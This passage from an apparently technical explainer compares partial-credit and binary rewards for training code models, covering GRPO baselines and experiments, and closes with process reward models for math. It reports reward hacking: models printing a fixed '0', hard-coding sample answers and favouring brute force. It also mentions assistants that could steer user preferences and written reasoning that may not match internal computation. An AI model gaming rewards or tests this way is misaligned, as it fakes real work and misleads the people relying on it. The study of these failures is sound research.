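A pass-rate reward equals the binary reward plus a bonus, which is the fraction of tests passed if the program fails any test and zero if it passes them all. The bonus would have to be the same for every rollout on a given problem to count as potential-based shaping, but a program that passes 84% of the tests gets a bonus of 0.84, one that passes 20% gets 0.20, and a correct program gets none.

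Li and colleagues show a real program that passed 84% of its tests. The task was to compute, for each entry in a grid of whole numbers, the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. The program divided very large integers and passed tests until it ran out of time. Suppose a policy can either write a brute-force program like this, which always passes 84% of the tests, or attempt a proper algorithm. The attempt passes every test 30% of the time, and otherwise has a bug and passes 20% of them. Its average pass rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

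| Average reward | Brute force | Proper algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Binary | 0 | 0.30 |

The two rewards favour opposite strategies. If the policy currently uses each strategy half the time, the mean pass-rate reward is 0.64. Brute force then has an advantage of +0.20 and the algorithm an average advantage of −0.20, so training moves the policy towards programs that never solve the problem. With the binary reward, the mean is 0.15, and brute force has an advantage of −0.15 while the algorithm averages +0.15.

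The pass-rate reward would favour the algorithm if the policy got better at writing it. If the policy writes the algorithm correctly with probability p, its average pass rate is p + 0.2(1 − p), which exceeds brute force's 0.84 only when p is above 80%. But as the policy uses brute force more, it attempts the algorithm less often and has fewer chances to improve.

One compromise is to keep the binary reward and add the pass rate with a small weight w, as KataGo did with the score. In this example, the algorithm still earns the higher average reward if 0.30 + 0.44w is greater than 0.84w, which holds for any w below 0.75. But if the algorithm succeeds only 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 0.208 and w has to be below about 0.016. The largest safe weight therefore shrinks as full successes become rarer, even though rare success is the reason for adding partial credit.

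GRPO also cancels the small weight w on the pass rate when no program in a group passes every test. Each reward in such a group is w times the pass rate, so the rewards' deviations from the mean and their standard deviation are both proportional to w. Dividing one by the other removes w, and the group produces the same update as it would with the full pass-rate reward. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so the update stays small.

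### What a baseline may depend on

Subtracting a baseline leaves the goal of training alone because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. Any change that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and the directions ∇ log π average to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of "so". Raising the parameter changes the log-probability of "so" at a rate of +0.2 and that of "but" at −0.8. Weighted by the token probabilities, these rates average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying both rates by the same baseline still gives an average of zero, however poorly the baseline estimates the expected reward. A baseline of 1 for "so" and 0 for "but" would instead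 give an average of 0.16, and subtracting it would push the policy away from "so" regardless of the rewards.

The baseline therefore can't depend on the token that the policy is about to choose, but it can use other information. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for using it, which is that the information is statistically independent of the next token given the text so far. A reference solution satisfies this condition because it is fixed before the policy writes anything. The group's other rollouts and their rewards also satisfy it, because the policy generates them independently. For example, a critic can use a solved Sudoku grid while the policy fills in the cells without seeing it.

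A baseline breaks the condition if it uses later tokens from the same rollout, the rollout's final reward, or feedback on the finished answer, because all of these can depend on the current token. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the rollout's own reward would make every advantage zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

The zero average also depends on how the trainer handles old data. The program that generates rollouts often assigns slightly different probabilities from the policy in training, because it uses an older copy or different numerical software. Trainers correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under the generating program, and they often limit, or *clip*, extreme ratios. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that with clipping,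 subtracting a constant from the rewards generally changes the average update.

Suppose the older copy gave both tokens in the example a probability of 0.5. The ratios are 1.6 for "so" and 0.4 for "but", and the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. If the trainer clips the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average becomes 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20. Subtracting a positive baseline then pushes the policy towards "so" for no good reason. Han and Hu correct this by subtracting the average, which they call score centering.

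### What the theorem leaves open

The shaping theorem holds for useless potentials as well as helpful ones. If someone reversed the potentials on the bicycle track, each forward move would earn −4 and each backward move +2. The best policy would still be to ride straight to the goal, but a beginner would have to learn this even though every immediate reward favored moving backward.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates, derived from the potential. The learner therefore starts with better estimates if the potential is good, and with errors it must correct if the potential is poor. The guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language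 Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so a developer can begin with a rough guess and improve it.

A test task from Ng and colleagues' paper, which Klassen describes, shows why shaping speeds up learning. A learner crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per move. Each move goes as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from there to the goal. Away from the edges, an attempted move towards the goal raises the potential by 1 on average. This cancels the −1 for the move, so the shaped reward averages 0. An attempted move away from the goal averages −2. The learner can therefore tell good moves from bad ones long before it first reaches the goal. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but a designer who knew that function would already know how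 to solve the task.

A policy that solved every problem would be best under both the binary reward and the pass-rate reward, because a program earns the full reward of 1 only by passing every test. But the two rewards rank imperfect policies differently, and trainers have to work with imperfect policies. On a hard problem that the policy never solves, the pass-rate reward might lead it to programs that occasionally pass every test, or might make it settle on brute force. The theorem can't be used to predict which will happen in a run of a few hundred or a few thousand updates.

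An unbiased gradient doesn't ensure that the model learns the same policy either. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) caution that their analysis of gradients at a fixed policy guarantees nothing about performance over many updates, because PPO and GRPO may follow different paths. A policy generates its own training data, so a few noisy early updates can affect which solutions it is trained on for the rest of the run.

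## Does rewarding the fraction of tests passed produce better code?

The most direct way to find out is to train the same model twice on the same problems, once with the binary reward and once with the pass-rate reward, and compare how many new problems each version solves completely. The French company Mistral did this with a 24-billion-parameter model over 250 training steps while developing its first reasoning models (*Magistral*, 2025). Its usual reward for code gave 0.1 for an answer in the right format and another 0.9 if the program passed all 20 randomly chosen tests. The alternative reward depended on the fraction of tests passed.

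Mistral's trainer discards groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. When Mistral rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the trainer discarded a third as much data as with a binary reward, and training ran faster. But the finished model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, and its answers lengthened more slowly during training. Mistral had found that average reward rose with output length, so slow growth was a bad sign. It kept the binary reward, and suspected that partial credit sends a false signal in favour of incorrect programs.

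Both runs in this comparison had the same number of updates, but the binary run used more compute. It discarded more programs, so it had to generate more to fill its 250 batches. With equal compute, the pass-rate run could have trained for longer, and the gap might have been smaller.

### Four longer comparisons

Li and colleagues removed that difficulty by giving both rewards the same number of rollouts. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so each run generated nearly 800,000 programs. They took the 3,521 training problems from LiveCodeBench and a similar collection, LeetCodeDataset, and tested the models on 403 other problems. They trained one of the models with both GRPO and RLOO, the relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

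| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass-rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The columns for one attempt give the chance that a single program passes every test. The columns for 16 attempts give the share of problems that at least one of 16 programs solves.

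In the GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward led clearly at first, but its lead faded as training continued. With one attempt per problem, the pass-rate and binary rewards finished within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth, Qwen3-4B scored 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward. With 16 attempts, models trained with the pass-rate reward scored lower in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. This may be because partial credit draws the policy towards a few approaches that pass many tests, leaving less variety among its attempts.

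Developers want partial credit mainly to help with problems that the policy would otherwise never solve. Li and colleagues therefore checked which training problems the DeepSeek model could solve at least once after GRPO training with the binary reward and with the pass-rate reward. Both runs solved 2,650 problems and failed on 774. The binary run alone solved 52, and the pass-rate run alone solved 45. The outcomes matched on 97% of the problems, so partial credit led the model to solve very few that it couldn't solve with the binary reward.

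The binary version solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate version missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate version solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so this comparison is weak evidence that the pass-rate reward does harm. It is stronger evidence that the reward brings no large benefit.

### Updates that cancel out

Li and colleagues ruled out the simple explanation that the tests for a problem tend to pass or fail together, which would make the pass rate nearly binary. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Because the reward did distinguish between many programs, the researchers looked at what the policy learned from those distinctions.

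They took an early version of the DeepSeek model from a pass-rate run and selected problems on which all 16 of its programs failed at least one test. For each problem, they asked the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 for solutions and kept the problem if one of them passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with a known correct program y*. They then applied one very small GRPO update, using only the 16 failed programs and their pass rates, and measured

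Δ = log π′(y* | x) − log π(y* | x)

where x is the problem, π is the policy before the update and π′ is the policy after it. A positive Δ means that the update made the correct program more likely. The model never trained on y* itself, which served only as a marker.

Most values of Δ were close to zero, so the pass-rate reward was barely better than the binary reward, which produces no update for such groups. Δ became noticeably more positive when the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group and gave it a reward of 1, whether the other programs received pass-rate or binary rewards.

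To see why the effect was so weak, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with one program at a time. Within the same group, some programs' updates made y* more likely and others made it less likely, so their sum was small.

For example, the pass-rate reward gave the brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests a larger advantage than another rollout on the same problem, which followed a more promising approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Fixing that error would have been a shorter route to a correct solution than starting from the brute-force program.

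To find out how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on tricks that happen to pass the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, which means that training strengthens a bad approach and weakens a good one in the same step.

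The 57% figure depends heavily on the judge. In the original setup, the judge could see each program's pass rate, and hiding it lowered the figure to 41.9%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge and the original instructions, the figure was only 23.0%, and the lowest from any combination of judge and instructions was 21.5%. The share of problems in which a harmful program scored best varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. A problem also counts as a conflict if only one pair among its 16 programs is badly ranked. In the original analysis, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one on 202 of the 318 problems. The pass rate is therefore a noisy guide to progress but still has some value.

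The measurement of Δ has limits too. A problem usually has many correct programs, and an update could move the policy towards one of them without making DeepSeek-R1's version more likely. Adding a correct program has a larger effect partly because the added program is a rewritten copy of y* and has much in common with it. Measuring a single small update also doesn't show the combined effect of hundreds. The measurement explains why the pass-rate reward might not help, but the evidence that it didn't comes from the full training runs.

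### One extra test out of fifty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences in pass rate count as much as large ones. Suppose a problem has 50 tests. In a group of 16 programs, eight pass 25 tests and eight pass 26, so their rewards are 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The better programs get an advantage of (0.52 − 0.51)/0.01 = +1 and the others get −1. If eight programs passed every test and eight passed none, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1.

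A program gets an even larger advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass an extra test. If 15 programs pass 25 tests and one passes 26, that one's advantage is +3.87. GRPO would give the same advantage to the only correct program in a group where the other 15 scored zero. The program might have passed the extra test because its algorithm is better, or because the expected output happened to be 0.

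The effect shrinks once the group contains a complete solution. If one program earns a reward of 1, eight earn 0.50 and seven earn 0.52, their advantages are +3.86, −0.34 and −0.17 respectively. The correct program dominates the update, and the one-test difference between the others hardly matters. GRPO therefore magnifies small differences mostly in groups where every program fails, which are the groups partial credit is meant to help.

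With RLOO, a program that passes 26 tests in the evenly split group gets an advantage of about 0.01, compared with 0.53 for a complete success in a group split between 1 and 0. Li and colleagues suggest this is why the pass-rate reward's early lead was much weaker under RLOO. But dividing by each group's standard deviation can't explain why the lead never led to a better final model, because RLOO skips that step and its runs also ended level. Mistral divided by the standard deviation of a whole batch of groups instead, which leaves small differences small, and its pass-rate run still finished behind.

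In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by ignoring small differences in pass rate, which may not mean that one program is more accurate. They trained a separate code-scoring model on pairs of better and worse programs, and accepted a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of its tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. When they used test results directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, they made the reward binary.

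### Credit for programs that merely run

Developers sometimes give partial credit for achievements short of passing a test, such as running without an error. This is appealing when a model barely knows the programming language. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code in languages with little training text, including Lua, Julia and Fortran. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they gave a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but produced wrong output.

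Two runs with the partial-credit reward scored 18.57% and 20.16% on a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 23.00% for the model trained on the binary reward. On problems held out from the training collection, they scored 13.33% and 15.62%, compared with 24.76%. The average reward from partial credits of 0.2 rose faster than the average reward from full solutions. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected the programs and found that the models often announced a "draft" answer and then ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed string such as "0".

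A short calculation shows why this pays. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p, and half of the failed attempts run without an error. The average reward for trying is

p + 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p

while printing "0" earns a reliable 0.2. Trying is better only if p is above about 11%. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, an average that includes many problems on which its chance was much lower.

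A pass-rate reward would give nothing to a program that prints the fixed string unless some test expected that output, so this failure reflects a problem with rewarding programs for running more than with rewarding them for passing tests. However, the researchers saw a similar failure when they based the reward only on the sample tests in the problem statement. Models were very likely to learn to write the expected answers into the program.

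Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went further and rewarded each stage of a working program: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 for passing tests. They rewarded printing because about a quarter of the failures they examined printed nothing, often because the program computed the answer but never displayed it. However, a program that just prints "0" would also get 0.6. After training, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60% in the best of three versions and fell in the other two. The best version passed at least one test on one of 20 problems, and the others passed none. The experiment can't show whether the staged reward helped, because it used only 20 problems and had no binary-reward run for comparison.

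### Experiments in which partial credit helped

Some developers have adopted partial credit and report good results. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on code with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passed 4 of 16 tests earned 0.25. The model's developers argued that a binary reward discards useful information from programs that fail only on corner cases. Reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on code, raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 58.5% to 61.6%.

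These two scores don't separate the effect of the pass-rate reward from the effect of the rest of the recipe, which included a term that trained the policy to imitate correct rollouts. That term favours complete solutions whatever the reward is, and might keep the policy from settling on programs that pass only some tests.

A different argument for partial credit starts from the tests. Developers increasingly have language models write them, and some of these tests are wrong. A correct program that fails one faulty test gets a binary reward of 0, but its pass rate is still high. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B with a reward designed for this situation:

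- 1.1 if the program passes every test
- −0.1 if it passes none
- 0.1 × (fraction of tests passed) otherwise

Passing 39 tests out of 40 therefore earns less than a tenth as much as passing all 40. The researchers compared this reward with a binary one on three sets of tests. The first, CodeContests+, already existed. They built the second, RobustTests, by having a language model write tests aimed at nearly correct programs, then removing invalid inputs with a checking program called the validator. They built the third the same way but without the validator.

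| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench, binary | LiveCodeBench, partial credit | Codeforces, binary | Codeforces, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 35.56 | 37.74 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 38.47 | 38.50 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | 35.91 | 38.15 |

Partial credit scored higher than binary rewards in all six comparisons. Its advantage was largest without the validator, at 1.19 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.24 on problems from the contest site Codeforces. With the validator, the gain on Codeforces almost vanished, as one would expect if partial credit mainly makes up for faulty tests. On LiveCodeBench, moving from CodeContests+ to RobustTests raised the binary-reward score by 2.43 points, more than switching to partial credit did.

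The validator rejected around 30% of the tests that the language model had written, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were also invalid. If a correct program fails two invalid tests out of 40 and the other seven programs in its group each pass 20, the binary reward gives all eight 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The reward above gives the correct program 0.095 and the others 0.05. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns this small gap into an advantage of +2.65 for the correct program. This division can therefore reinforce correct solutions that fail invalid tests, but it can also reinforce lucky guesses, and the overall effect depends on which are more common.

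Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on partial credit. Removing partial credit clearly hurt performance, but weights of 0.05 and 0.20 gave similar results. This is consistent with how GRPO cancels the weight in groups where no program passes every test, though the cancellation isn't exact because programs that pass nothing get a reward of −0.1.

### Giving hard tests more weight

Most tests in a typical collection are easy, which distorts the pass rate even when every test is valid. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured how often programs from Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a large set of contest problems. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed each one. The remaining tests, such as inputs too large for a slow algorithm, have little effect on the pass rate.

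Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and 10 hard ones, each passed by 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. The pass rates are 90/110 = 0.82 for A and 55/110 = 0.50 for B, so A gets the higher pass-rate reward even though only B passes any hard tests.

Giving less weight to tests that more programs pass still leaves A ahead of B, because there are so many easy tests. With the weight e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of programs that pass the test, an easy test has a weight of 0.150 and a hard one 0.670, so A scores 90 × 0.150 = 13.5 and B scores 50 × 0.150 + 5 × 0.670 = 10.85. Wang and colleagues therefore also divide each weight by the number of tests with a similar ρ. This reduces the weight of an easy test to 0.0015 and of a hard one to 0.067, so A scores about 0.14 and B about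 0.41.

Their method, VeRPO, adds this weighted score to a binary reward for passing everything. They tested it mostly in a setting where the model has up to four attempts at a problem and sees the test results after each one. These are the scores from that setting:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64 | 29.41 |
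| Binary part of VeRPO | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Binary part of VeRPO plus pass rate | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

The full VeRPO method beat ordinary GRPO by 8.83 points on Codeforces, but partial credit accounts for only part of that gain. VeRPO's binary part, which includes a discount for solutions that take more attempts, beat ordinary GRPO by 3.07 points on its own. Adding the plain pass rate contributed another 1.07 points, while adding the weighted score instead contributed 5.76. The plain pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, in line with the results from Mistral and from Li and colleagues. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered the full method's Codeforces score from 40.44 to 38.05.

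VeRPO's average gain over GRPO across six benchmarks was 1.26 points when the model had one attempt per problem and 3.12 points when it had several. VeRPO scores the program from each attempt separately, whereas ordinary GRPO gives all the attempts in a rollout the same advantage, so part of the larger gain may come from better credit assignment between attempts.

Xiaomi had already used a similar idea to train its model MiMo. According to Li and colleagues, Xiaomi grouped tests by difficulty and gave partial credit for each group, but evaluated this reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training recipe. Li and colleagues approximated the method by using three models to sort each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, and giving the harder ones more weight. With this reward, the DeepSeek model scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16, slightly below its scores with either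 the binary reward or the plain pass rate.

This is compatible with the result for VeRPO, because the methods differ. Li and colleagues fixed their weights before training, while VeRPO recalculates its weights for each group as the policy improves. VeRPO also corrects for the number of easy tests and keeps a separate reward for complete success. When Wang and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty without correcting for their number, the model scored lower than with ordinary GRPO on three of five benchmarks, but higher on Codeforces. Li and colleagues caution that Xiaomi has not published enough detail to reproduce its method exactly.

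### Grading a repair

When a model repairs existing software, it can also earn partial credit for how closely its change, or *patch*, resembles the one a human programmer made to fix the problem. SWE-RL, a 2025 project, uses this reward, and Li and colleagues cite it among projects with strong gains on real software repairs. Comparing text requires no tests, which helps with large programs that are slow or difficult to run. However, a correct patch can earn little if it looks quite different from the human one, and a patch made useless by one wrong character can earn nearly full credit.

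A graded reward can also reduce unnecessary edits in patches. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained to fix bugs with a reward based only on tests solved 55.1% of tasks, but it changed 13.8 lines per task, and only 30% of its edits were necessary. When the reward also measured how well the edits matched the necessary ones, the model changed 3.0 lines per task and 65% of its edits were necessary, while its success rate stayed about the same at 55.3%.

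Combining the test reward with only a reward for avoiding unnecessary edits reduced the success rate to 52.3%, presumably because the safest way to avoid unnecessary edits is to make very few edits. The final reward made patches smaller without reducing correctness, but it didn't produce more correct patches.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

If partial credit helps mostly at the beginning, a trainer could start with the pass rate and switch to the binary reward later. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training that included such a warm-up. It introduces DELTA, which contains families of artificial programming problems, some of which the original model fails to solve even in many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, the trained models abruptly reached nearly perfect accuracy. The researchers also explored other techniques, such as replaying earlier experience and ordering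 the problems by difficulty, so the warm-up may explain only part of the improvement.

Li and colleagues tried the same schedule on ordinary contest problems, with the pass-rate reward for 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. The DeepSeek model scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16. Using the binary reward throughout gave almost the same scores, 40.6% and 57.6%, so the warm-up didn't help. But the score with 16 attempts was 2.2 points higher than with the pass-rate reward throughout, which suggests that switching to the binary reward avoided the loss on that measure.

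The models' starting points explain much of the difference. With the binary reward alone, the DeepSeek model learned to solve 2,702 of its 3,521 training problems at least once, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. On DELTA's hardest problem families, the model being trained has no successes, so a binary reward never changes its policy. Even a noisy signal is then useful if it leads to one complete solution. A method that solves one DELTA problem is also likely to work on many others in its family, which fits the sudden jump to high accuracy. Methods carry over less easily between contest problems.

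### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments report a score on some version of LiveCodeBench, but the versions, models and lengths of training differ, so only the direction and approximate size of each change can be compared.

| Source | Reward compared with a binary one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Pass rate | −2 |
| Li and colleagues, four comparisons | Pass rate | −1.3 to +1.0 |
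| Wang and colleagues | Pass rate | −0.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | VeRPO: binary plus weighted tests | +2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three comparisons | Up to 0.1 for partial success, 1.1 for a full pass | +0.6 to +1.2 |
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, two runs | 0.2 for running without an error | −4.4 to −2.8 |

Replacing the binary reward with the plain pass rate lowered the score slightly in four of six comparisons and raised it by at most one point in the other two. Rewards that kept a large bonus for passing every test produced more consistent gains. The bonus limits how much the policy can gain from programs that never quite work. Giving partial credit a small weight isn't enough by itself, because a weight of 0.2 was already too much when a program could earn it just by running without an error. Partial credit has to be for something that is hard to achieve without making progress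 on the problem.

The number of unsolved problems matters less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues trained only on problems the model had solved in 20% to 90% of its earlier attempts. Even at a 20% success rate, all eight programs in a group would fail only about 17% of the time, so groups seldom lacked a correct program to reward. Partial credit still helped, which again suggests that faulty tests were the reason. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 60% to 70% of groups produced no update under the binary reward. VeRPO reduced this to less than 25% for most of training. Rewarding the plain pass rate also cut the number of these groups substantially but lowered the scores, so having more groups produce updates wasn't enough to improve results.

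Chance may account for several of the smaller differences. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' main Lua model scored 23.00%, while two others trained with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%. This three-point spread between nominally similar runs is larger than most of the changes in the table, and few of the comparisons include repeats of each run. On LiveCodeBench, the partial-credit Lua runs scored within or just below that range, so the stronger evidence against partial credit is the drop of 9 to 11 points on the held-out problems and the programs that printed "0".

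## How can a single step of reasoning be given a score?

Tests can grade a finished program, but no comparable check exists for a single line of a solution to a math problem. Developers who want to reward individual steps usually train a process reward model (PRM). This is typically a language model that takes the problem and the solution so far and outputs the probability that the latest step is good. The PRM is trained on labeled examples of steps, so what "good" means depends on where the labels come from.

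A step can be good because it is correct, or because it makes a correct final answer more likely. Suppose a policy has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem and starts by restating the question. The restatement is correct but leaves the chance at 0.4, so it is good only in the first sense. Suppose instead that the policy writes 7 × 8 = 54 and corrects it on the next line. If the policy catches such slips nearly every time, the wrong line hardly lowers its chance of success. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, point out that some incorrect steps even help, because they rule out an approach.

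### Marks from human readers

The simplest source of labels is a person who reads the solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used this method in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

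For comparison, the researchers trained an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which learns from final answers alone to predict whether a solution will be correct. They then generated 96 solutions per test problem with each version of the policy and chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model's scores.

| How the policy was trained | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
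|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, though it used one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind those right answers was more often faulty. In one solution, the model correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get the right total for two days.

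The PRM had little advantage over the ORM. When used for ranking, it had an error rate of 14.1% against the ORM's 14.8%, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems, and the order reversed after reinforcement learning. The rates of faulty reasoning are too uncertain to separate the two, since the human raters often disagreed. One reason for the similar results is that the ORM had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step marks 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Another possible reason is that they started the PRM from the ORM's weights and had few human marks to train it further.

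In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. To get more from each label, the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, since it must have misscored at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as much data as a similar selection method.

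The labels stop at the first mistake. Every step of a correct solution is right, so the labels add information beyond the outcome only when a solution is wrong, by showing where the first mistake is. If that mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information in addition to the one bit from the outcome.

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by having them choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, all generated by the same policy. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew as the number of solutions increased.

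The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though, so the labels might not explain the gap. The researchers therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions and used the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. The gap was smaller when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels, because checking only the final answer wrongly marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

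### The safety argument for marking steps

Lightman and colleagues also favour scoring steps for safety reasons. An outcome reward reinforces any reasoning that ends in the right answer, even reasoning that no person would accept. Rewarding steps that people have marked as sound trains the model to reason in ways that people endorse, and its reasoning should be easier to follow. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds that developers often expect a safer method to reduce performance, but this one improved it, at least in mathematics.

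The experiment supports only part of this argument. OpenAI's announcement describes a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but in the paper the researchers trained only the reward model on the step marks and deliberately left the policy that wrote the solutions unchanged. They showed that a PRM is good at picking out correct solutions, but did not test whether a policy trained on its scores would reason in ways that people endorse.

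Uesato and colleagues make a related argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. But Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps may not represent the computation inside the network, so a model could learn to write steps that people endorse while reaching its answers another way.

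Both arguments depend on labels that record a person's judgement of the step itself. If the label records only whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, the PRM rewards whatever leads to that answer, as an outcome reward does. Most later PRMs use this second kind of label because it is cheaper.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human readers with sampling. They cut a solution off after each step, had a language model called the *completer* finish it eight times, and compared the final answers with the known one. They define two labels for the step:

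- soft label: the fraction of the K continuations that reach the right answer
- hard label: 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

The soft label is an estimate of the value function, and it applies to the completer, whichever model wrote the step. A promising step gets a low label if the completer is too weak to finish the solution, and a wrong step gets a high one if the completer usually repairs it. If the completer's true chance of success is p and its K continuations are independent, the standard error of the soft label is

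√(p(1 − p)/K)

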